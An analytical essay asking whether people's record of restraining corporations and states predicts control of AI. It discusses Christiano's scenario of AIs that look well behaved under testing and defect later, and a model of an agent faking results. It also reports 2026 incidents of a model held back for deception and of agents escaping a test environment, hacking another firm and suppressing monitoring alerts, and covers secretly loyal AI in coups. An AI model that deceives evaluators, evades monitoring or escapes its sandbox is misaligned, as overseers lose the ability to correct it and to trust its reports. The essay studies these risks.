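# Does human control over corporations and bureaucracies show that humans will keep control of AI?

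## The argument, and whether people do control corporations and states

Many people who study artificial intelligence (AI) fear that machines will one day be far more capable than any person, pursue goals that nobody meant them to have, and be impossible to stop. One reply is that people already live with institutions that have similar traits. Corporations, government bureaucracies and states are stronger than any individual, outlast their own members and pursue goals no single person chose. On this view, people have lived with these institutions for centuries and have mostly restrained them, so they will restrain AI too.

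How reassuring this is depends on how closely AI resembles corporations and bureaucracies, and on how people have restrained those institutions in practice. Several writers accept the resemblance but see it as a reason to worry.

### Institutions as artificial agents

The comparison is older than computers. The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes opened *Leviathan* (1651) by describing the state as an "artificial man", an automaton like a watch, which people build for their own protection. In *The Handover* (2023), the political theorist David Runciman partly accepts this image. A state's decisions take effect on a scale that no person could manage alone, and its machinery keeps running whoever is in charge. Hobbes expected some monarchs to be fools and wanted a state that would work anyway. Runciman does not think that a state is cleverer than its citizens, and neither did Hobbes, who thought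 groups were usually stupider than their members.

Modern states and corporations are also easy to copy from one country to another, and from the seventeenth century onward they spread across most of the world. Runciman calls the result the First Singularity, after the futurists' word for a moment when thinking machines transform human life. Life expectancy more than doubled, and economies that had barely grown for millennia began to grow rapidly.

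The computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers (2012) reached a similar view from AI research in *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures*. A standard AI textbook defines an agent as anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them, and a corporation does both. It owns property, signs contracts, sues, makes plans and spends money to carry them out. As evidence that a large firm is a separate agent from even its most powerful member, Kuipers notes that Apple pushed out its own founder, Steve Jobs, in 1985, which could not have happened if the two had been one agent.

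The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi made a looser version of the comparison in *The Economist* in June 2023. They started from a popular joke that likened chatbots to the shoggoth, a shapeless monster in H. P. Lovecraft's fiction that rebels against its makers. They argued that people have lived among shoggoths since the industrial revolution, in the form of markets, bureaucracies and even electoral democracy. *Shoggoths amongst us* (Farrell 2023) explains the mechanism. A carmaker needs to know what a battery costs but not how anyone mines the lithium, because the price summarizes knowledge scattered among many people. Bureaucratic categories summarize the lives of citizens in the same way. No individual can grasp the whole of either system. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, condense human writing in much the same way, and Farrell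 expects them to overturn us no more and no less than markets and bureaucracies already have.

Farrell and Shalizi do not believe that markets or language models are agents, which weakens any reassuring argument drawn from their work. If markets have no goals of their own, people's record of taming them is weak evidence that people can tame something that has goals. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, published in *Science*, they and their co-authors, the psychologist Alison Gopnik and the sociologist James Evans, attribute the habit of seeing agents to the difficulty of thinking about very large systems, which tempts people to turn them into characters in a story (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025). The paper allows that more agent-like AI could arrive some day. Companies now run language models as agents that plan and finish software jobs of a day or more, so the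 comparison to a library catalogue covers less of the technology than it did in early 2025. Farrell and Shalizi have kept their position, repeating in *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) that it is a category error to see language models as self-motivated agents in the making.

### The three premises

Written out in full, the reassuring argument has three premises:

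1. Corporations and states are powerful, goal-directed systems whose goals differ from those of the people they affect.
2. People have kept them under control.
3. What kept them under control will also work on AI.

The argument's conclusion is that people will keep control of AI. "Control" here means the ability to steer a system, correct it and, if necessary, shut it down.

Hardly anyone defends the argument in so simple a form. The economist Robin Hanson comes fairly close, since he expects ordinary law and markets to keep working. Runciman accepts something like premise 1 but doubts premise 2, writing of states and corporations that "we cannot be sure these devices remain under our control". Farrell and colleagues would object to the word "goal-directed". Still, premise 1 is the easiest to grant for the sake of argument. A firm that depends on profit has a different goal from its customers,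 even if, as Kuipers points out, American law gives its directors considerable freedom to consider workers, neighbours and the environment.

### Grace's substitution

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts makes the most careful use of the comparison. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) first sets out the standard case for expecting catastrophe, which is roughly as follows. Superhuman AI systems will probably be goal-directed, because goal-directed systems are useful and because training may produce them even when nobody intends it. Their goals will probably be terrible by human standards, because good goals are hard to specify and instil, while goals that are useful for a time and disastrous later (such as "maximize company revenue") are easy to find. Enough such systems would take control of the future from humans, either in a rapid coup or by slowly accumulating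 money and power.

Grace then restates the argument with "corporation" in place of "AI". A couple of lines no longer fit, such as the one about machine learning, but most still do. Corporations are goal-directed because being goal-directed is profitable, nobody knows how to give them exactly the goals that humanity would want, and they gather resources and outperform individuals. By the same reasoning, corporations should end up destroying humanity or running the future without it. Hardly anyone believes this. People think corporations cause real problems, but usually not human extinction.

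Corporations might be safer than AI because they consist of humans, who can rein them in somewhat, or because they aren't smart enough or don't pursue their goals coherently enough. Grace answers that anyone who offers one of these explanations admits that the original case about AI was incomplete. If corporations are safe because they consist of humans, then the case about AI has to include the line "and AI does not consist of humans, and this is what would have saved us".

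If the stated premises fit corporations about as well as they fit AI, and the conclusion fails for corporations, then those premises are not enough to establish the conclusion for AI. The argument needs another premise. That premise may be true, so the comparison does not show that AI is safe, and Grace does not claim that it does. She ends the same essay by calling existential risk from AI a reasonable concern, while doubting that anyone has shown it to be overwhelmingly likely.

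Some of the missing premises are harder to supply than others. "AI does not consist of humans" is plainly true, so it needs no further defence, and the dispute moves to whether firms have been kept in check because they are made up of humans. A reader commenting under Language Log's *A dangerous degree of accidental intelligence*, a blog post about the *Economist* essay, wrote that a market or a bureaucracy would cease to exist if humanity did, but the AI that people fear would carry on. Shalizi had conceded much the same contrast in Three-Toed Sloth's *On Shoggothim* (2023), which describes the older systems as ones that "actually run on human beings". The premise about intelligence is harder to supply because it requires claiming, with some reason for thinking so, that AI will become much more capable than a whole company of people working together. The premise about coherence needs a similar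 claim about how single-mindedly an AI would pursue its goal. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, has listed such differences, and Grace's test does not rule them out.

Another way to resist the test is to accept the conclusion about corporations. They have not ruined the world yet, but that record covers only a few centuries. Runciman says that if the world does end, through war or the exhaustion of its resources, states and corporations will have ended it.

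That reply is stronger when applied to governments, and Grace's choice of corporations as the example is open to a fair objection. The governments of the United States and China are far more powerful than any company, and anyone worried about the most powerful AI systems should compare them with the most powerful human organisations. If "government" replaces "AI" in the standard case, the argument no longer sounds silly. Governments built enough nuclear weapons to devastate much of the world and came close to using them, for example in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. They have also seized enormous power over their own people and killed millions of them. Corporations may behave well partly because governments do not let them keep nuclear arsenals and would move against any company that looked like becoming a rival.

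However, no government has ever ruled everyone or lasted forever, so the record of governments does not straightforwardly support the standard case either. That record still greatly weakens the objection that "hardly anyone believes this".

### What "under control" could mean

Grace describes the problems that corporations cause as ones people can keep under control, "for some definition of 'under control'". The qualification matters because controlling an institution can mean being able to dissolve it, being able to change what it does while it goes on existing, or only getting acceptable results from it. People can get acceptable results without any power to dissolve or steer the institution, just as a well-kept cow can live acceptably without controlling the farm. Kuipers, in a dystopian passage, suggests that humans face subjugation by corporations and are no more threatened with extinction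 than the chicken or the dairy cow.

The tobacco industry is a useful test because the main facts are not disputed. Governments could always dissolve a tobacco company, and in 1911 the US Supreme Court ordered the break-up of the American Tobacco Company, which had a near-monopoly. The order did not restrict the tobacco trade itself, and the successor firms, including R. J. Reynolds, went on to sell far more cigarettes than the original company had.

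Steering took much longer. Studies in Britain and the United States tied smoking to lung cancer in 1950. The US Surgeon General's report came in 1964, warning labels in 1966, and the end of cigarette advertising on American radio and television in 1971. In 1998, 46 states won a settlement of more than $200 billion along with limits on marketing, and the Food and Drug Administration gained authority over cigarettes only in 2009. During those decades the tobacco companies were also influencing the public. Gladys Kessler, a federal judge, ruled in 2006 that they had conspired for about half a century to deceive the public about the dangers of smoking.

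Whether tobacco is a case of successful control probably depends on the decade. The share of American adults who smoke fell from about 42 percent in 1965 to under 12 percent in 2022, a success for public control of an industry that fought it throughout. But the World Health Organization estimates that tobacco killed 100 million people in the twentieth century. Society could survive half a century of slow correction partly because cigarettes kill their users one at a time and because the industry, despite its lobbying, never became strong enough to prevent correction. An AI system might harm many people at once, and it might become too powerful to correct.

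Nazi Germany is the harder case. The economist Brad DeLong (2025), in *Before ChatGPT, There Were Markets, Ministries, & Meritocracies*, lists the bureaucracy of the Holocaust among the cautionary tales of what he calls slow AIs. Germans could not dissolve that state. Officers tried to kill Hitler in July 1944 and failed, and the armies of other states destroyed the regime the following year, in a war that killed tens of millions of people. Nor did the regime produce acceptable results, since it murdered six million Jews and millions of others.

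Hitler and the men around him could steer Nazi Germany very well, other Germans could steer it only a little, and its victims could not steer it at all. In August 1941, after public protests that included a famous sermon by Clemens von Galen, the Catholic bishop of Münster, Hitler halted the central programme for gassing disabled people, which had by then killed about 70,000. Doctors and nurses soon resumed the killing in hospitals by drugs and starvation, so the protests had only a brief and limited effect. The case shows a few people controlling an institution and using it against everyone else, rather than an institution escaping all human control. Runciman's fears about AI include this kind of control by a few, which a claim that "people" control something obscures because it doesn't specify which people.

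None of this weakens Grace's test, which needs only the fact that corporations have not wiped humanity out. But it does weaken premise 2, which has to support a prediction about the future. The two cases support the narrower claim that institutions have sometimes restrained other institutions, often late and sometimes with terrible suffering. Courts, state governments and armies did the restraining. Farrell and colleagues make the same observation about milder cases. Libel law, deposit insurance and the US Securities and Exchange Commission tempered the effects of print and markets, but people inside and outside those systems had to fight for them and then keep revising them.

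### Corporations as misaligned AI

Two science fiction writers used the same analogy to argue that the runaway machines are already here. Ted Chiang (2017), in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, starts with Elon Musk's example of an AI that is told to pick strawberries and turns the whole surface of the Earth into strawberry fields. Chiang wondered how a machine could be so clever without ever considering whether its plan was a good idea, then realized that corporations behave this way all the time. The people who run them can reflect, but the market does not reward them for it. Chiang writes that society did nothing to align the goals of Facebook and Amazon with the public good. He concludes that the fear of superintelligent AI reflects how capitalism already works, and that we should worry about the power of technology companies instead.

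The psychiatrist Scott Alexander replied within weeks in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (Slate Star Codex, 2018). He agrees that corporations resemble the feared AIs, since both are non-human optimisers that push hard towards a target and ignore whatever else people value. But he argues that this resemblance cannot show that the feared AIs are imaginary, just as the resemblance between stars and fusion power plants does not show that engineers will never build a fusion plant.

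Alexander has the stronger argument in this exchange, at least on the question of AI. The two halves of Chiang's essay conflict. If society failed to align Facebook, a company with human managers in a country with courts and a legislature, that is a bad precedent and gives people more reason to worry about AI. Chiang's complaint about corporations may well be right, but it is evidence against premise 2, and so it weakens any reassurance readers might take from the essay's dismissal of AI risk.

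The other writer, Charles Stross, gave a talk to a hackers' congress in Leipzig in December 2017 that is more useful here because it covers how restraint works and where it fails. In *Dude, you broke the future!*, Stross (2018) calls corporations "very old, very slow AIs". Whatever its stated purpose, a company must bring in revenue to survive, so all companies share revenue as a goal. Stross's example is the car industry, which, together with oil, road-building and insurance, reshaped cities and laws around itself. Road accidents kill about one and a quarter million people a year. Stross also credits regulation, since cars lacked standard seat belts in the 1950s and crumple zones in the 1970s, and now have both because governments required them.

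Stross describes two ways that kind of pressure fails. One is regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to run the body meant to regulate it, often because nobody outside the industry understands the technology well enough to do the job. Five years earlier, Kuipers had raised the broader worry that although humans make the laws that bind corporations, corporations now have so much influence over lawmaking that humans may no longer be able to change those laws. The other is that regulation arrives too late. European rules on website cookies arrived in 2011, when companies already had other ways of tracking people. Uber had been operating for eight years when the European Court of Justice ruled that it was a taxi service, and by then it had spread around the world and driven rival firms out of business. In these examples, both the companies and the courts moved at human speed, and Stross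 expects law to do worse against AI that changes faster than that.

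## Would law, markets and contracts restrain AI as they restrain firms?

Robin Hanson is more hopeful than Stross that law can keep up. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Quillette, 2023), he argues that AIs are supplied by companies, governments and non-profits, which can already do far more than any individual. These organisations test their systems closely because testing is cheap and because failures embarrass them and leave them liable for the damage. Customers can also switch to a rival with a similar product. Hanson calls the likely result "lawful capitalism".

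Hanson argues that a misbehaving AI does most of its harm to the company that made it and the customers who use it, so both have good reason to look for trouble. He compares the worst failures to military coups or managers stealing from a firm's owners, events that usually leave the rest of the world unharmed. Where an AI could hurt outsiders more than its maker, he would extend liability law and perhaps make insurance compulsory.

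Some people think humans keep the peace because they care about each other, and worry that an AI might not care. Hanson replies that economists attribute this peace mostly to legal punishment and social disapproval. These can deter even someone without a conscience, as can the fear that successfully seizing other people's property would encourage others to seize theirs.

Even if all this is right, it doesn't show that people will keep control of AI. Hanson accepts that AIs might gradually become richer than humans, who "might no longer be at the center of running our civilization". He argues only that people would get acceptable results, which is the weakest of the meanings of "control" distinguished in the tobacco case.

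### Christiano's scenario

In *What failure looks like* (2019), AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes a world in which people lose control even though Hanson's institutions all keep running. He begins by observing that trial and error works well for goals that are easy to measure within a short time. It can find out how to get Bob to vote for Alice, but it is much worse at helping Bob decide whether he should.

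Institutions already judge success by proxies, such as using profit to measure value to customers. Christiano expects AI to pursue these proxies so hard that they no longer match what people want. Companies would raise profits by manipulating customers and capturing regulators. Police forces would reduce complaints by suppressing them, and legislators would pass laws that only seem to solve problems. For a while people would notice these failures and fix the measures. Eventually the system would become too complicated for people to fix unaided, so they would give that job to AI as well and judge it by another proxy. Because people would be getting richer in the meantime, they might never all agree that things had gone wrong.

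The second half of the scenario is more violent. Training keeps whatever performs well, and a system that sought influence would perform well in order to get it. Tests for good behaviour would then favour systems that are good at looking well behaved. Christiano argues that people can suppress such systems only while they understand more than the systems do. The systems would stop cooperating once a war, a cyberattack or some other shock left people unable to recover. He doesn't know how often training would produce such systems, but he finds it very plausible that it would do so by default.

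If he is right, liability law would be unreliable, because it depends on complaints, audits and court evidence, all of which AI would learn to manipulate. The best historical objection I know of is from the researcher Ben Garfinkel, who points out that since the industrial revolution people have relied on more and more proxies, and pursued them harder, while life has mostly improved. This is evidence against the first half of the scenario, but it comes from a period when people could still see that a measure had failed and replace it.

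### What the economics of agency shows

Hanson's reply, *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019), treats an AI as an agent in the economist's sense, a party who carries out a task for a principal. An agent can earn an agency rent, meaning a payment beyond the cost of its work, because the principal can't see everything it does. Hanson expects these rents to grow roughly in line with the value of the work. He reads Christiano's story as requiring the losses to grow so much faster that people end up worse off than they were without AI.

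Hanson knows of nothing in the large academic literature on agency showing that delegation goes worse when agents are smarter. Economists have found that it goes worse when results are noisy and when agents can hide their actions, are hard to replace or can easily coordinate with each other. Their models usually assume perfectly rational agents, and the losses from delegation are still modest. Hanson asks readers to imagine a twelve-year-old monarch who needs people to run the kingdom, and it is far from obvious that the child would be better off with stupider ministers.

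An invented example shows why the losses are modest. An owner hires an agent for a project that is worth 100 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. The chance of success is 0.5 if the agent does nothing and 0.9 if it makes an effort, which costs it 10. The owner can't see the effort and can't fine the agent, but can promise a bonus *b* for success. The agent will make the effort if

0.9*b* − 10 ≥ 0.5*b*, which means *b* ≥ 25.

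With a bonus of 25, the agent can expect 0.9 × 25 − 10 = 12.5, which is its agency rent. The owner can expect to keep 0.9 × (100 − 25) = 67.5. An owner who could watch the agent work would pay it 10 and expect to keep 80, so being unable to observe effort costs the owner 12.5. Making the agent smarter changes none of these numbers, because it already chooses its best option.

Now suppose the owner learns about success only from a reading, and the agent can fake a good reading at a cost of 5. Faking earns the agent 25 − 5 = 20, which is more than 12.5, so it fakes the reading and makes no effort. The project succeeds half the time, but the owner pays the bonus every time and keeps 50 − 25 = 25 on average.

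An owner who knew about the trick would have paid no bonus and kept 50, because faking pays at least as well as honest effort whatever the bonus. So the trick would cost even a well-informed owner 17.5. The owner loses a further 25 only because they didn't anticipate the trick.

In 2020 Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson reviewed the agency literature and consulted several economists to see what it implied about AI. They concluded that the literature doesn't refute Christiano. The principal in a standard model is like the well-informed owner, who knows every action the agent could take. Such a model can't be used to estimate how likely an AI is to find a harmful action that nobody had thought of, because it assumes that this never happens. Carlier and Davidson found only two papers in which the principal was less rational than the agent.

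They also asked Christiano whether his scenario needed unusually large rents, and he said it didn't. The agent in the example can earn its 12.5 by honest work. The model ends when the owner pays, so it doesn't cover whether the agent then saves the money, buys more computers or uses it to attack the owner. In Christiano's story the AIs collect ordinary rents for years, and the worst harm comes later, from how they use those rents.

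Hanson replied in the comments that he had said only that anyone who thinks AI is radically different from the agents economists have studied should have to argue for it, not that the literature was strong evidence against Christiano. He added that real employers are often unaware of what their employees could do, and that if the usual models missed much because of this, economists would have had good reason to build better ones. He also complained that "your assumptions might be wrong" is an objection people can make to any theory in any field.

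I think Hanson is right about who bears the burden of proof when AIs are roughly as capable as the people they work for. That burden is easier to meet for much more capable AIs. Carlier and Davidson conceded that unawareness on the scale Yudkowsky fears would break with past experience, which counts against his scenario. But they thought it would follow fairly naturally from a sudden and very large gap in intelligence.

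### Who enforces the contract?

Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, challenged the example of the child monarch. Edward V of England was twelve in 1483 when his protector took the throne as Richard III and probably had him killed. Athitthayawong of Ayutthaya, now Thailand, was ten and had reigned for 36 days when his chief minister deposed him. But this list leaves out children whose ministers served them well, and ministers have also deposed many adult kings. To show that the gap in ability caused these depositions, someone would have to compare how often child and adult monarchs lost the throne.

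Armstrong's main point holds despite that problem. Economists mostly study agents in countries with working courts, and they assume in their models that somebody will enforce the contract. Richard III, by contrast, had no court above him. Whether agency rents stay modest therefore depends on whether institutions could detect and punish a powerful AI that broke its contract.

Carlier and Davidson were less worried about this. They thought contracts would remain enforceable while AIs were about as smart as humans, or if other powerful AIs did the enforcing, and that people who found they couldn't enforce terms on AIs would soon stop using them. Their argument is reasonable for failures that show up early, but it doesn't help against the influence-seeking systems in Christiano's story, which keep to their terms until people can no longer punish violations.

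Courts also supply terms that the parties left out. A worker paid by the box to carry boxes across a room will walk around a vase in the way, although the contract never mentions vases. The computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield applied this to AI in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018). Nobody can write a contract that covers every situation or a complete set of goals for an AI. Human contracts work anyway because law and shared norms fill the gaps. An AI doesn't start with that background, so its designers have to give it a way to work out what a court or a community would read into its instructions.

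Today's language models have learned from so much human writing that they can probably guess most of the unwritten terms. Getting them to respect those terms is harder. In *Governing AI Agents*, the legal scholar Noam Kolt (2026) describes a user who tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The instruction leaves out which customers the agent may target and how it may market to them. American law expects a human agent to make a reasonable guess at what the principal wants, and sometimes to ask. The principal can sue an agent who abuses the position.

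Kolt doubts that such threats would work on an AI, which may not care about money. Programming it to care about its own money would create the conflict of interest that agency law exists to control. He adds that translating the legal duty of loyalty into a form that works for AI is, on some level, the alignment problem.

So for now, any legal restraint on AI has to work mainly through the companies that make and use it, and Hanson wants the pressure put on them. But a company that fears a lawsuit still needs to know what its AI is doing, and Kolt expects monitoring to become expensive when AI agents work at superhuman speed and scale. Companies can use other AIs as monitors, which Kolt finds promising but potentially dangerous.

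### Why firms are easier to police than AI

Christiano claims that people can suppress only what they understand, yet governments have managed to police large firms. Eliezer Yudkowsky offers a good explanation in Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*. A firm greatly outperforms an individual only at work that can be divided among many people. Boeing can design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could. But if a company the size of Microsoft had tried to play Go in 2010, it could have done little better than pick its strongest player, and it would have lost to the world champion. In 1999 Garry Kasparov won a chess game against "the World", a team of tens of thousands of people who voted on each move.

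Yudkowsky thinks corporate strategy is more like Go than aircraft design, and that firms are usually worse strategists than their smartest employee. If he is right, a regulator with a few very able people has a decent chance of working out what a firm is trying to do.

Firms have other limits. Adding staff doesn't make anyone think faster, and AISafety.info, a website that explains AI risk to newcomers, points out that no number of people could write an operating system in a minute. A firm can't copy its best engineer or redesign its employees' brains. It also operates among rival firms, governments and trading partners that are about as clever as it is.

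Several of these limits no longer apply to AI systems in late 2026. They read, write and act much faster than people do, and a company can run as many copies of a trained model as it can find computers for. They can also do work that doesn't divide neatly among many minds. Programs have beaten the best human Go players since 2016, and AI systems now prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. The limit on self-redesign has also partly gone, because AI models do a growing share of the work of building their successors, although people still direct it.

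The presence of equals is the one limit on firms that mostly still applies to AI. Several companies sell models of similar ability, so no single AI is far ahead of the rest. Hanson's argument depends most on this condition, but it may not last. Yudkowsky worries that if AI starts to improve itself very quickly, a two-month lead could become enormous. Even if there are many AIs, they may not check each other. Hanson himself lists easy coordination between agents among the things that make delegation go badly, and copies of one model may coordinate very easily.

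### Two tests in 2026

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a new model it had planned to launch in October. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, cited high levels of deception. The model would also go beyond what people had asked of it without checking with them, the kind of gap-filling that agency law forbids.

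This is close to what Hanson predicted. A company tested its product, found that it misbehaved and gave up the sales. OpenAI gave up less than it might have, because it already had other new models to sell. According to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, it had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more models the week before. The decision also can't settle Hanson's dispute with Christiano, who expects such tests to catch models that deceive clumsily but miss those that deceive well.

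Holding back a release also does not prevent harm from a model that the company is running internally. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta called the company a public nuisance and asked a judge to order it to change its practices and surrender any profits from the risky ones. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem that every major AI lab has found, and that it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

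For Hanson, the suit shows that existing law can reach a company whose AI harms outsiders, without a special AI statute. The suit came four months after the break-in, and the court has not yet decided whether OpenAI broke the law. The fines look small. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, puts the civil penalty at $2,500 per violation and says that OpenAI allegedly told the state it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, each defendant would owe $200,000. Court-ordered changes or the loss of profits could hurt the defendants far more.

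The worst problem for Hanson's argument is getting reliable information. Boone reports that Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's disclosure that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. This resembles the faked reading in the example above, except that OpenAI found out and said so. Bonta also accuses the company of refusing to give his office details of all the incidents it knew about. If that is true, the state, like the owner in the example, was relying on information that someone else controlled.

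Fifteen states have demanded more openness from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California Attorney General Rob Bonta's office is also building its own AI expertise, according to The Standard's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*. That expertise should make the office less dependent on what companies choose to tell it.

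## Did institutions stay controllable only because people staff them?

Courts, regulators and rival firms restrain an institution from outside. Its own staff can also restrain it by refusing to do the work. A government, for example, can't collect taxes or put down a protest unless enough people are willing to carry out its orders. Grace raised the possibility that this dependence on staff is what has kept corporations safe, and that AI would lack it.

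Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that corporations and states will themselves become harder to control once AI does the work that people do now, even if no AI ever tries to seize power.

Kulveit and colleagues call an institution aligned to the degree that it does what people want, and they think people align institutions in two ways. Explicit alignment comes from deliberate acts such as voting, striking and boycotting. Implicit alignment arises because institutions need human work and cooperation, so they have to keep people alive, fairly healthy and fairly willing. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that the implicit kind does more to keep institutions aligned, and that people overlook it because they have never seen an economy or a state without it. If AI removes the need for people, implicit alignment disappears. Explicit alignment also weakens, because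 a strike has no force if nobody needs the workers.

The damage can then spread, because a company that has replaced its staff can spend its profits on lobbying and advertising that make it easier for other companies to do the same. Kulveit and colleagues call the whole process gradual disempowerment. By the end, humans can no longer command resources or influence what happens, even though nobody staged a takeover.

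The economic argument starts with consumer spending, which makes up about 70 percent of US GDP, and pay for labour, which has made up about 60 percent of GDP for over a century. People therefore do much of the work of production, and their purchases determine most of what gets produced. Someone buying a cup of coffee relies on farmers, shippers and baristas who mostly act out of self-interest, and can pay for it because somebody values the buyer's own work. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving and arithmetic, and workers moved on to other tasks. If AI can do nearly all tasks, wages will shrink and so will people's spending. The economy might still grow quickly, but more and more of it would serve AI systems.

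Being needed has never guaranteed good treatment, though. Planters in the American South depended on enslaved workers and gave them as little as they could. Workers benefit from being needed only if they can refuse to work, leave or organise. Being needed isn't always necessary, either. Retired people in rich democracies do little paid work, yet governments spend heavily on them, partly because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that these countries still need almost everyone else to work. No country has had an entirely retired electorate, and the closest case is a state funded mainly by oil.

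### States that live on oil

Political scientists call a country a rentier state if its government gets most of its income from sources such as oil rather than from taxing its citizens. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) treats these countries as a preview of life with advanced AI. An ordinary government gets back some of what it spends on schools and protecting property, through taxes. A government with oil can get by with paying only for what it takes to move the oil from the ground to the port.

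Drago and Laine expect AI to give governments the same incentives, but stronger. Oil runs out, so its owners have some reason to develop another source of income, and they still need people to run the army and the civil service. AI could eventually do those jobs too. Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money as a warning sign. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5 percent of the average rich country's revenue in 2022, whereas oil supplies about 30 percent of Norway's and 75 percent of Saudi Arabia's.

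Political scientists dispute whether oil props up autocracy. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, objected that most studies covered short periods and could mistake a lasting feature of a country for an effect of its oil. They used data going back to 1800 and methods that account for such features, and found no sign that oil props up autocracy.

Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reexamined the same data. No country produced a significant amount of oil before 1918, and only four did so in 1949, so most of those two centuries contain no information about oil. Until the 1970s, a handful of international companies kept most of the profits from oil outside the West. Governments then nationalised the industry or forced the companies to give them better terms.

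From 1940 to 1980, countries with and without oil became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without oil did so at more than twice the rate of oil producers. Haber and Menaldo had pointed out that most resource-rich states grew more democratic over time, but Andersen and Ross showed that states without oil made much more progress.

Andersen and Ross have the stronger argument because they can explain why the same data produced both results. But they show only that oil helps existing autocracies survive, which isn't enough to support Drago and Laine's argument. It doesn't follow that a democracy with a new source of income will become an autocracy. Drago and Laine themselves cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those that were already fairly democratic did not.

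Private companies now collect most of the income from AI, as they did from oil before 1980, when oil did little visible harm to democracy. If AI destroyed most jobs, the obvious remedy would be to tax those companies and pay everyone an income, but this would make the government more like an oil state after 1980. Kulveit and colleagues warn that citizens who live on such payments would lose their economic leverage over the state, which would gain leverage over them.

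Norway is the hardest case for this theory to explain. It is a rich, stable democracy with a sovereign wealth fund worth $2.2 trillion (Thorsson, 2026, *Norway raises oil, gas revenue forecast to $78 billion for 2026*). Drago and Laine attribute its success to the strong democracy and honest civil service it had before it found oil.

Norway also never stopped taxing its people. Taxes other than those on petroleum came to just over 40 percent of mainland GDP in 2025, according to Statistics Norway's *High and declining surplus*. The government puts its oil money into the fund and aims to spend only the expected return, so it still needs taxpayers. A well-run democracy can evidently choose to keep depending on its people when it has another source of income. Unlike Norwegians, however, people put out of work by AI would have no wages to tax.

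Oil states also differ in how they treat people whose taxes they don't need. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both were very poor autocracies in the 1970s, and both later had resource income of slightly over $8,000 per person a year. Oman cut child mortality from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, where the president's circle kept the money, infant mortality was still 109. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers share the wealth when they face a serious threat of revolt. Omanis had little influence over their sultan as taxpayers, but he still had reason to fear an uprising. Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of revolt would work against a government with AI surveillance and cheap autonomous drones.

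### Soldiers who refuse

A ruler who wants to crush a revolt has so far needed soldiers, and soldiers sometimes refuse. In August 1991, senior Soviet officials, including the head of the KGB and the defence minister, detained President Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. They wanted the KGB's Alpha unit to storm the Russian parliament, where Boris Yeltsin was leading the resistance. The unit's officers refused, and the coup collapsed after three days.

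Refusal doesn't always work. In Beijing in 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters around Tiananmen Square. China's leaders replaced him, other officers obeyed, and the army killed hundreds of people or more. Yudkowsky has remarked that even tobacco companies consist of people who would balk at some orders, but their refusal can stop an order only if enough of them refuse at once.

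Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes how AI could remove this check. It concerns AI that surpasses the best human experts at such things as weapons design, strategy and hacking, and identifies three risk factors:

- AI systems that replace soldiers and officials could be openly loyal to one leader. A head of state might insist, as commander-in-chief, that military robots obey his orders, and their designers might never settle what the robots should do when an order is illegal.
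- AI systems could be secretly loyal to someone else, most likely the head of the company that built them. One generation of AI could pass the loyalty on to the next, until it reached systems that the army uses.
- A few people could have sole access to the most capable AI and use it to plan a coup, build weapons or hack into the army's robots.

A plotter wouldn't have to wait for a fully automated army. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

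Engineers could in principle train military AI to refuse illegal orders, perhaps more reliably than frightened young soldiers do. Forethought recommends this, along with buying military AI from several suppliers and never letting one person command enough of it to stage a coup. But current military AI follows instructions, and its operators have to judge whether those instructions are legal. Commanders may not want a weapon that can refuse their orders, and in a constitutional crisis the authorities may disagree about which orders are lawful. Soldiers are to some extent able to refuse orders whether or not their commanders want them to be, but somebody has to decide to build that ability into AI, and the people with the most say over that decision may be the ones it is meant to restrain.

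### Does a company need a human in charge?

The law might preserve the check inside companies by requiring people to run them. Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, requires a corporation's directors to be human. The rules are looser for limited liability companies (LLCs), a more flexible kind of firm.

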